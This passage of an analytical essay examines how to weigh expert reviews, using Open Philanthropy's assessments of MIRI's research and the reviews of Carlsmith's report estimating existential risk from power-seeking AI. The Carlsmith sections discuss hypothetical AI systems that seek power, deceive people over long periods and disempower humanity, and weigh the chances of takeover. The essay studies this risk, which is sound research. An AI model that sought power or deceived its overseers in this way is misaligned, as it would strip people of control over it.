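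The choice of papers affected his numbers. He had listed "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as a single result because MIRI was interested in the relation between them. His list also included a game theory paper that the funder did not review, and he gave it a more than 40% chance of getting a "good" from an outside academic.

### What the reviewers wrote

The HOL paper received the kind of review that Soares had given a 10% chance. Its one outside reviewer found it exceptionally well written, called the results "an important milestone", and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that the authors had not tried their method on a realistic self-updating program. Soares may have gone wrong by imagining a less specialised reader. Open Philanthropy had particular difficulty finding anyone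 with the right background, and the person it found knew the field well.

The other outside reviews were less enthusiastic. One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" thought the theorems seemed correct but did not find them particularly interesting, and the other was "not extremely impressed" but allowed that others might be. One reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, and the other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main ones in a day or two. Soares had described the complaints very accurately. An outside reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" wrote that an existing framework would have been completely sufficient, and an adviser asked why the authors had not taken a standard approach. Soares recognised the adviser's comment as the response he had imagined.

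Soares's probabilities were less accurate than his descriptions. The reviewers did not use his labels, but a natural translation gives one "good" for the HOL paper, two "mehs" for "Inductive Coherence" and two "bads" for "Asymptotic Convergence". Multiplying the probabilities he gave these outcomes yields 0.0044. Someone who knew nothing about the papers and gave each label a one-in-three chance would have scored 0.0041. Soares did little better because of the praise for the HOL paper. On the other four reviews, his score was 3.6 times the uninformed forecaster's. He was not too pessimistic overall. If the reviewers judged independently, his probabilities implied a 51% chance of at least one "good", and there was exactly one. But five reviews are far too few to show whether a forecaster is reliable.

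Soares had also written that he would be quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws. One of them found several in the proof of the main theorem of "Asymptotic Convergence". For example, "Asymptotic Convergence" uses a bound on the probability that a random total exceeds a given number. The bound holds only if that number is fixed in advance, but in the proof the number itself depends on chance. The reviewer concluded that the proofs did not establish the results, although considerable effort could probably repair them. The paper's other outside reviewer also found the argument insufficiently rigorous. Soares replied that the proof was "a bit lax" and pointed to clarifications of two of the gaps by Jessica Taylor, a co-author. He did not address the problem with the bound, for which the reviewer had suggested a fix. Nobody called the theorem false, but the gaps are fair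 evidence about MIRI's care in writing up proofs, and MIRI had given no reason beforehand to discount such a finding.

The advisers judged progress separately from importance, as Beckstead had asked. In the two published reviews of the HOL paper, the advisers credited it with progress on MIRI's problem, but one rated it about as promising for safety as other proposals and the other less promising than usual. The advisers who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" saw little progress and little special relevance to safety.

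Soares had said he would be very surprised if an adviser claimed to understand exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty and still thought that "Inductive Coherence" had no bearing on it. No adviser said quite that, and the one who reviewed the paper thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged a result they had not fully understood. The adviser who reviewed "Asymptotic Convergence" wasn't entirely sure which obstacles to safe AI MIRI had in mind.

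Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Its staff summed up their discussion with the advisers by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

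### Why the forecasts give no likelihood ratio

Each of Soares's numbers is an average of two that he did not state:

P(good) = P(progress) × P(good if progress) + P(no progress) × P(good if no progress)

His forecast for the HOL paper was 10%. If he was also 80% sure that the paper was real progress, the following pairs all fit that forecast, but praise would mean something quite different under each. The last column is for a reader who thought progress was 50% likely before the review.

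| P(good if progress) | P(good if no progress) | Overall | Likelihood ratio of "good" | Reader's belief after "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 | 50% |
| 9% | 14% | 10% | 0.64 | 39% |

It is unclear from Soares's email whether the 12% and 2% are closest to what he meant. Good work is usually more likely to be praised, which favours those figures, but he had reasons to think that praise would depend mostly on whether the reviewer happened to like this kind of mathematics.

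According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI predicted that reviewers were relatively unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be so whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. The reviews could still be some evidence of progress under this prediction, because "relatively unlikely" could mean a 30% chance of impressing a reviewer if there had been progress and 10% if there had been none. One unimpressed reviewer would then have a likelihood ratio of 70% ÷ 90%, or 0.78, which would barely change a reader's belief. Four of them, judging independently, would lower a reader's belief in progress from 50% to 27%. One impressed reviewer, with a ratio of 3, would bring it back to 52%. The published outside reviews contain four lukewarm or negative verdicts and one very favourable one, so a reader who accepted these figures and applied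 them to every paper would end up about where they started. If the chance of impressing a reviewer were 10% in both cases, the reviews would not change the reader's belief at all. If it were 50% with progress and 10% without, the same five reviews would lower that belief from 50% to 32%. MIRI's wording fits a 30% chance given progress as well as it fits a 10% chance, so Beckstead needed to ask for the numbers.

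### What Soares had meant

The missing numbers led to a misunderstanding. Later in 2016, in a public exchange about the review, Soares said he thought the funder had taken him to mean that the outside reviews would provide little evidence but the advisers' reviews would provide a good deal. He had meant that the papers themselves provided little evidence about MIRI's technical output, and that the advisers would need to discuss the details with MIRI to see why they mattered. He was therefore surprised when the funder gave significant weight to the advisers' reviews, and he said its staff had not expected that reaction.

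If Soares had made a separate pair of forecasts for the academics and for the advisers, this would have been clear before anyone read a paper. If he thought the advisers were nearly as likely to rate MIRI's progress low when it had made progress as when it hadn't, he would have had to write down two similar numbers, and Beckstead could have asked why the funder should consult the advisers.

Soares's complaint about the choice of papers has some merit. In his account, the interesting discovery was that the obvious method in "Inductive Coherence" was hard to combine with the one in "Asymptotic Convergence", and trying to combine them led to "Logical Induction". An outside academic who received only one of the two papers was poorly placed to judge that. The adviser on "Inductive Coherence" did notice this difficulty from a MIRI blog post and thought it perhaps more interesting than the paper,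 but was still not very optimistic.

### Yudkowsky's argument about simple results

Before the review, the funder also received excerpts from an email in which Yudkowsky gave a general reason to expect useful safety research to look unimpressive. Soares printed the excerpts with his comments. Yudkowsky thought any technique people could really use in a safe AI would have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with it themselves. He thought difficult proofs, by contrast, showed where MIRI was "flailing around" in confusion. To illustrate, he compared the simple idea of a causal model with the many complicated theorems the computer scientist Judea Pearl had proved about such models.

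His other example was the off switch. Seeing that nobody knows how to design an AI that is indifferent to whether people press the switch takes more thought than joking that the AI might harm whoever holds it. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, had proposed a design that didn't work. Yudkowsky still counted the proposal as progress, because people who had seen it fail knew there was a problem to solve.

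The argument is plausible, since many good ideas look obvious once somebody has stated them, but worthless ideas look obvious too. At best, Yudkowsky's point brings the likelihood ratio of "this looks easy" close to 1, which makes the remark little evidence for or against a paper. The argument also weakens the best review MIRI received, because if difficulty is a sign of confusion, praise for the HOL paper as demanding work is little evidence of its value for safety. Soares's forecasts are consistent with this, since he thought the HOL paper was less likely than "Inductive Coherence" to strike the advisers as important for AI risk.

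Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't answer the reviewers' more serious objections. The adviser on "Inductive Coherence" complained that the paper guaranteed only how a system would reason eventually, when people need to know how it will behave after thinking for a limited time. A reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought it was nearly self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a theory meant for reasoners who lack it. Both objected that the papers answered the wrong question, and that objection doesn't depend on how easy the answers looked. Soares did reply to this kind of objection, and a reader can assess his reply without spending five years on the problem. He argued that earlier theories of ideal reasoning could not run on any computer at all, so even an absurdly slow method was an advance.

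### Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis, a long-standing critic of MIRI within the effective altruism community, thought that MIRI was explaining the verdict away. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, Dewey had put in his 100 hours, and the funder had brought in experts. If MIRI's work had still been misunderstood after all this, Lewis wrote, MIRI looked "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought the simpler explanation was that its research was on the wrong track or not very good.

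His objection is that MIRI can dismiss any verdict by saying the reviewers misunderstood. Nobody is likely to arrange a review with more sympathetic or better-informed readers, so if this one could not count against the agenda, no feasible review could. The objection has less force against Soares's position on the papers themselves, because he largely accepted the criticism of them. He wrote that he agreed with nearly all of the harsher review of "Asymptotic Convergence" and shared a reviewer's lukewarm opinion of "Inductive Coherence". The misunderstanding he claimed was mainly about why the research mattered. The reviewers also appear to have made some specific mistakes. One asked why "Asymptotic Convergence" had not considered a standard method of combining forecasts, and Soares replied that the paper included an example constructed to show how such methods fail.

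Soares accepted part of the blame. He told Lewis that he was surprised by the gap between MIRI and Dewey, though not by the gap between MIRI and most of the other advisers. About halfway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had learned, and Soares discovered many points on which he thought he had conveyed one idea and Dewey had taken away another. Soares concluded that MIRI's reasons were much less obvious to other good researchers than he had believed. That is a sensible lesson, but an informed and friendly reader is also more likely to remain unpersuaded if the reasons are bad. Soares should therefore have become somewhat less confident in the agenda too, unless he thought a correct agenda would have been just as unlikely to persuade Dewey.

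### One new reviewer and a larger grant

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave it $500,000 in 2016. The grant was not a favourable verdict on the papers. Open Philanthropy's reasons included doubts about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the problem of aligning AI with human values, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It also noted that Christiano, who had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

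Lewis then made his own prediction by betting Carl Shulman, another researcher concerned with AI risk, $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. The loser would pay a charity of the winner's choice. An even bet makes sense for Lewis only if he thought a more favourable review was less likely than not, so he had publicly stated which outcome would count against his view.

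In 2017 Dewey published an essay on the kind of research in the five papers. He gave this research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it matured and they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Few AI researchers were enthusiastic about MIRI's approach, and Dewey counted this as evidence against it, because he would have expected a reasonable number to recognise good basic science even in an unfamiliar style.

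Dewey also suggested a test of the misunderstanding theory. If poor communication had produced the low opinions, he would have expected the reviewers to describe the papers inaccurately and dismiss them all. But most of their descriptions seemed accurate to him, and some reviewers had admired the HOL paper. This is a good argument about the papers but a weaker one about the agenda, since several advisers had said they were guessing at MIRI's reasons. Dewey also gave the best argument on the other side. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, was an important step forward in philosophy, yet few philosophers had taken it up. Observers had apparently misjudged that work because it lacked advocates, and they could make the same mistake again.

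He admitted that he did not know how many strong advocates among AI researchers it would take to change his mind. In October 2017 the support of one such researcher led Open Philanthropy to change its decision and award MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The funder said it had decided largely because of a very positive review of "Logical Induction" by this machine learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field, and was rated as outstanding by at least one of the funder's close advisers. Until then the funder had found nobody comparable in these respects who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* put the sum at $1.25 million a year, half of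 a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and described it as by far the largest contribution MIRI had received.

The review supports a narrower claim than the size of the grant suggests. After weighing its advisers' opinions and arguments, the funder was still sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but the claim that it had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" now seemed much better supported. One excellent researcher's enthusiasm is reasonable evidence for such a modest claim, because few researchers of that quality would admire hopeless work. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such researchers the funder had consulted, which it did not report. The funder also published no forecast of the review, and it announced its three criteria for the reviewer together with the verdict, so outsiders can't tell whether it had settled on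 them beforehand.

MIRI had made an informal prediction, however. At the time of the 2016 grant, it considered "Logical Induction" more impressive than its older work, and Soares had described the earlier papers as steps towards it. The 2017 review partly supported Soares's view, but only one reviewer did. Lewis conceded the bet, and Shulman chose MIRI to receive the $1,000. Lewis also acknowledged that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. But he had bet on what the funder would say, and the funder changed its mind mainly because of one new opinion.

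Later grants are weaker evidence still. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years. It wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) that it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as before, and that a committee's combined judgements set the amount. It gave another $7,703,750 in 2020. The funder's published reasons contain only one strongly favourable new review of the research, so the growing sums alone don't show that MIRI's reputation rose steadily.

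### MIRI's later judgements of its own research

In his comments on the 2016 reviews, Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving its chosen problems or failing to. MIRI's later progress reports were discouraging, but they concern different research from the papers reviewed in 2016. In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to new research directions, most of which it kept private. It announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that these had produced less concrete progress than it had expected and that it was scaling them back. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that they had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main focus.

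MIRI had not given up the Agent Foundations work that the reviewers had judged in 2016, though some readers took the update as an admission that the sceptics of that year had been right. In the same update, MIRI described new theoretical work by Scott Garrabrant, lead author of "Inductive Coherence", and by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel as the most interesting research it had written up in public that year. The failure of the private research counts a little against the judgement of the people who had chosen both lines of work. But MIRI's leaders reported that failure against their own interest, which makes Lewis's comparison with a mystical tradition look too harsh.

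By 2024 MIRI was turning from technical research to policy and public outreach. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) welcomed the change and agreed that technical work was very unlikely to make AI safe quickly enough, given how fast AI capabilities were improving. The funder's advisers had raised a related worry in 2016. They strongly agreed that the Agent Foundations work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. The change suggests that MIRI's leaders came to share the worry about time, but they could think the research was too slow to continue and still think the early papers were good.

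## Which claim a review tests, and the reviews of Carlsmith's report

In 2016 Beckstead asked Open Philanthropy's advisers separately whether a MIRI paper made progress and whether it would make AI safer, so they could credit the progress and still doubt the safety benefit. Reviewers of an argument can likewise judge its conclusion, each premise, the inference from the premises to the conclusion, and the writing. Praise for one is often very weak evidence that another is good.

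Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) put the chance that humanity would permanently lose power to AI by 2070 at about 5%. Carlsmith wrote the report for his employer, Open Philanthropy, which then asked people to review it. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" and put the probability at 77%. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, wrote "Great work!" and put it at 0.5%. Ben Garfinkel, in a review also titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found the report much clearer than almost all other writing on misaligned AI, and his estimates imply a probability of 0.4%. Reviewers praised the writing whether they thought 5% was far too low or far too high, so their praise is almost no evidence about the conclusion.

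A reviewer who shows that a premise is false shows that the argument fails, but the conclusion may still be true for another reason. For example, one of Carlsmith's premises is that people will have strong incentives to build dangerous systems, but he points out that someone might build one out of scientific curiosity, without such incentives.

Garfinkel agreed with much of the report but was least convinced by instrumental convergence, here the inference from an AI system's flawed goals to its seeking power. Thorstad, another reviewer, later wrote *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which raises five challenges to theorems that people use to support this inference. The theorems concern when artificial agents will seek power. If the challenges succeed, the theorems don't establish the inference, but it could still be correct. Carlsmith had tried not to rely on modelling AI as maximising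 a mathematical function, so his argument might survive without the theorems.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith writes about AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

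| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
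| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Anyone who accepts the six probabilities must accept their product as the chance that all six premises are true. A critic therefore has to dispute the probabilities or argue that a catastrophe could happen in some other way. Instrumental convergence is part of the case for premise 3, not a separate premise, so a reviewer who doubts it has to express that doubt by giving premise 3 a lower probability.

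Carlsmith was least sure how to think about premise 3. He expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but thought developers might align their systems well enough for the situations those systems would encounter. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the loss of all human power.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely much on the numbers. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. Because the result is a product of several probabilities, small changes in each can change it a lot. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, for example from 65% to 75% and from 40% to 46%, would have doubled the product.

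### The commissioned reviews

Open Philanthropy published reviews from twelve people, and an academic economist declined to publish one in the same format. Four of the twelve were philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, Thorstad and David Wallace. Four others already worked on AI risk: Soares, Garfinkel, Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda. The rest were Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the debate; an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team; and an anonymous academic computer scientist.

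The table is ordered by overall probability of catastrophe. Soares's probabilities for the premises are quick estimates that multiply to 69%, but his overall figure comes from a shorter version of the argument. The last row is from a separate exercise with superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
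|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
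| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

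The highest overall estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. The median is about 3%, with seven reviewers below Carlsmith's 5% and five above it. Someone could truthfully cite these reviews as evidence either that Carlsmith's estimate is typical or that careful readers of the same argument hardly agree.

Most of the gap at the bottom of the table comes from two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Thorstad's answers on these are 400 and 80 times lower than Carlsmith's, which together make his result 32,000 times lower. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. If we leave out Thorstad and the computer scientist, who may have misunderstood the last premise, the widest disagreements are about whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and whether they will cause $1 trillion of damage.

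Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070, but very likely to do great damage if people built them under the conditions in premises 2 and 3. The engineer expected APS systems by 2070, but was optimistic that smaller accidents would lead people to correct the problem before it caused $1 trillion of damage. If APS systems arrived in 2030, Wallace would lose his main reason for a low estimate, while the arrival would fit the engineer's forecast. Their final estimates alone don't show this disagreement.

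### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters to read the report and answer nearly the same questionnaire. The Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy paid for it after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose wealth had supported the fund. The superforecasters first answered alone, then moved to a shared platform where some other superforecasters joined them and they could challenge each other. Good Judgment invited final changes in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's last forecasts.

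Compared with Carlsmith, the superforecasters gave higher probabilities to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. They roughly agree with him about the first four premises taken together. Carlsmith's probabilities give a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI will cause $1 trillion of damage by 2070, and the superforecasters' medians give about 10%. They disagree about whether such a disaster would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which Carlsmith thought 40% likely and the superforecasters 5%. Their overall estimate of 1% therefore mainly reflects their confidence that people would recover from the damage, and is poor evidence that people needn't worry about misaligned AI.

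Carlsmith put premise 6 at 95%, while the forecasters' median was 40%. He regarded the premise as largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters. But replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so the premise matters less than the gap between the two estimates suggests.

That product is also well below the 1% the superforecasters gave when asked for an overall probability. This doesn't show that they made a mistake, because the median of several products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to two premises. The first gives 90% and 20%, the second gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives 20% to both. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%.

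Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. A critic could cite the group's 1% estimate and a worried person its 6% estimate, but the 6% assumes that AGI arrives and allows another 130 years.

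### Does multiplying premises push the answer down?

Soares agreed that the chance of catastrophe was at least 5%, but he thought Carlsmith's method tended to give answers that were much too low. People who want to appear reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability not far from 50%. At 50% each, six steps multiply to 1 in 64 (1.6%) and three to 1 in 8 (12.5%), whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the number of steps. A commenter under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* pointed out that one could always add more conditions, such as no freak event in physics destroying the universe first. Ten extra conditions at 99% each would lower any estimate by about a tenth.

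People may also forget to take the earlier steps into account when they estimate a later one. Suppose three things must go wrong for a catastrophe, and the world's response to AI is equally likely to be good or bad. Each thing has a 10% chance of going wrong if the response is good and a 90% chance if it is bad. Taken separately, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But if the first thing goes wrong, the response is probably bad, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If both go wrong, the chance of the third is 89%. The correct answer is 50% × 82% × 89%, or 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

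Carlsmith had foreseen both problems, and he replied that some predictions come true only if many separate things happen, such as someone being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after winning the lottery. If the three steps in the earlier example had no common cause, 12.5% would be the correct probability. Estimating the conclusion directly isn't necessarily safer, because people can forget how much it requires. He accepted that general incompetence or very fast progress in AI might make several of his premises true together, but he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives.

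Carlsmith had also added a three-premise version of the argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He acknowledged that this was a weak check, because he had chosen the new probabilities to be consistent with the old ones.

Soares's other complaint was that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on a long list of conditions, so that humanity would survive if any one of them failed. Soares thought survival might instead depend on several conditions, such as humanity having at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem being fairly easy, and researchers taking alignment seriously and dealing with it competently. A cautious person might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own estimates, but used them to show that the same modest-looking uncertainty can produce a survival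 probability of 95% or 22.5%, depending on which outcome has to meet all the conditions.

Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that people might survive without all three conditions. A research community that was not very competent, for example, could still solve an easy problem. The full calculation is

P(survival) = P(all three) × P(survival if all three) + P(not all three) × P(survival if not all three).

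In Soares's example, the chance of survival is 100% if all three conditions hold and zero otherwise. Changing that zero to 40% raises the total chance of survival from 22.5% to 53.5%.

The same formula applies to Carlsmith's argument, because 5.1% covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. He would have added a percentage point or two for other catastrophes from power-seeking AI. A person who believed both his 5.1% and the 22.5% from Soares's example would have 72.4% left over. They would have to divide this between survival without all three of Soares's conditions and catastrophe without all six of Carlsmith's premises. Neither list is complete, so this is a good way to use both.

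Lifland made a similar objection. He thought the six premises encouraged readers to ask whether a particular AI system would disempower humanity, when survival requires reaching a state in which nobody deploys such a system. To take invented figures, if twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying one, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Lifland therefore thought very high probabilities for some premises might be justified, even though they look overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that the report could say more about the need for such a state, but thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too much, including human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

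The choice of definition can also lower an estimate. A commenter under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that a narrow definition moves some dangers into another category, which may leave readers feeling safer than they should. Lifland estimated a 30% chance of a catastrophe that satisfied the six premises and a 35–40% chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI.

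Some reviewers' answers multiplied to a lower probability than their overall estimate. Garfinkel was surprised that his came to 0.4%, because he would have predicted a couple of percent. He thought the many conditions might have biased the result downwards, even if the argument needed them. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he wanted to correct for this bias. These gaps are evidence that splitting the argument into conditions affected the answers, but they don't show which answers were more accurate, because Garfinkel's couple of percent might have been too high.

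### What the reviews changed in Carlsmith's view

By May 2022, when Carlsmith announced that his estimate had risen above 10%, most of the commissioned reviews were in, but he didn't attribute the rise to them in his note. Moving towards the typical reviewer's estimate would have lowered his own. One criticism, from Soares, did support a higher estimate. Soares thought there was only a narrow range of ability in which an AI system could do $1 trillion of damage but not kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he had been considering a higher probability for premise 5 for reasons of this kind.

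After the superforecasters reported, Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat in their direction, but not much. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their numbers on questions so far in the future, where they had less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

His last reason is legitimate if he had expected the result. Carlsmith recognised that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, lower ones should reduce it. Suppose his estimate was 10%, he thought there was an 80% chance that their numbers would be lower, and he would have risen to 14% if they were not. Their lower numbers should then have reduced his estimate only to 9%. But he had not written down a forecast of their verdict, so although he thought afterwards that he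 would have expected lower numbers, which is plausible, nobody can check it.

His first reason is weaker, and he partly said so himself. Good forecasters may be better than other people at deciding how much weight each consideration deserves, and that skill may not show much in their written arguments. If so, Carlsmith could read every review, find nothing new, and still have reason to change his mind.

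### Can reviewers test a breakdown they have accepted?

A reviewer who supplies six probabilities tests at most the premises, and Aschenbrenner's review shows how little testing that can involve. He had read Carlsmith's numbers before giving his own, and he adopted them for three of the six premises. He found the breakdown less useful from premise 3 onwards, because he wanted to distinguish AI that was subtly misaligned from AI that would deceive people for twenty years. He accepted 40% for premise 3 but explained that nearly all of it was for the subtle kind, so he and Carlsmith gave the same number for different beliefs.

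The mismatch may also have affected his result. For premise 5 he mostly counted catastrophic disempowerment, but he then gave premise 6 a probability of 50%. If he had counted only catastrophic cases, premise 6 should have been close to 100% and his overall estimate about 1%, twice what he reported.

The reviewers tested the breakdown better when they departed from it. Aschenbrenner said in his general comments that the danger seemed to depend on either long-term deception by many AI systems together or a sudden leap in AI abilities. Carlsmith denied that his argument needed either, a disagreement that none of the six probabilities could express. Garfinkel questioned whether the argument applied equally to a single AI system and to a large collection of systems working together like a company.

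Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the argument down differently, into four claims: that some AI systems will be capable enough to threaten humanity, that some of these will have misaligned goals, that some of the misaligned ones will seek power, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. Because misalignment and power-seeking are separate claims here, someone who shares Garfinkel's doubt about instrumental convergence could accept the claim about misalignment and reject the one about power-seeking.

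A breakdown can also leave out a question, so reviewers are never asked to answer it. None of Carlsmith's premises directly addresses whether a misaligned AI system, weighing its chances of success against the cost of failure, would decide that seizing power was worth it. Carlsmith later admitted that his report had been "somewhat guilty" of giving too little attention to such trade-offs. A reviewer could have given premise 4 a probability of 65% without considering them.

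Good Judgment did ask the superforecasters whether the product of their answers differed from their direct estimate of the risk, but only after they had worked through all six premises. A better test would randomly divide the reviewers into three groups and show one the six premises, another Soares's conditions for survival, and the third no breakdown, before asking everyone for the same overall probability. If the groups' answers differed greatly, the organisers would know that the breakdown had influenced them, though not which group was closest to the truth.

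## Who is qualified to judge, and how far judges agree

Carlsmith's reviewers all read the same report, yet their highest risk estimate was nearly four million times their lowest. A reader who can't settle the dispute from the arguments has to decide which reviewers deserve more weight, and whether twelve opinions are much better evidence than two.

### Expertise on a question

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman defines an expert on a subject as someone who has many more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than most people, and who can use that knowledge to answer new questions. On this definition, eminence in a nearby field is only indirect evidence of expertise. Hinton won his Nobel Prize for work on how neural networks learn, which is relevant to whether training can give a system unintended goals, but hardly relevant to whether governments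 would react in time to a first disaster.

Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree:

- the arguments each side gives, and how well each answers the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what people who can judge expertise think of the experts, including the degrees and prizes they have awarded them
- the experts' interests and biases
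- their track records

Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust. A layperson can't check an astronomer's calculations, but can see whether an eclipse happens on the day she predicted. We won't find out whether AI causes a catastrophe in time for such a check to be useful, so readers have to rely on records on related questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this an average probability of 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%. It happened in July 2025, so the specialists' forecast was better, but still poor.

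Another test comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuition of fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed to trust an expert's intuition only if the situation has regular patterns and the expert has been able to learn them through practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses who can tell that a premature baby has an infection before the laboratory results arrive meet both conditions. People who predict politics decades ahead meet neither, although they may feel just as confident. One person can also have skilled intuition for some parts of a job but not others.

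These conditions apply to intuitive judgements. A reviewer who finds a contradiction in an argument doesn't need to meet them, because other people can check the contradiction. But an estimate of the probability that humanity will lose control by 2070 is largely intuitive, and nobody has practised making such estimates and learned how they turned out.

### Four groups of judges

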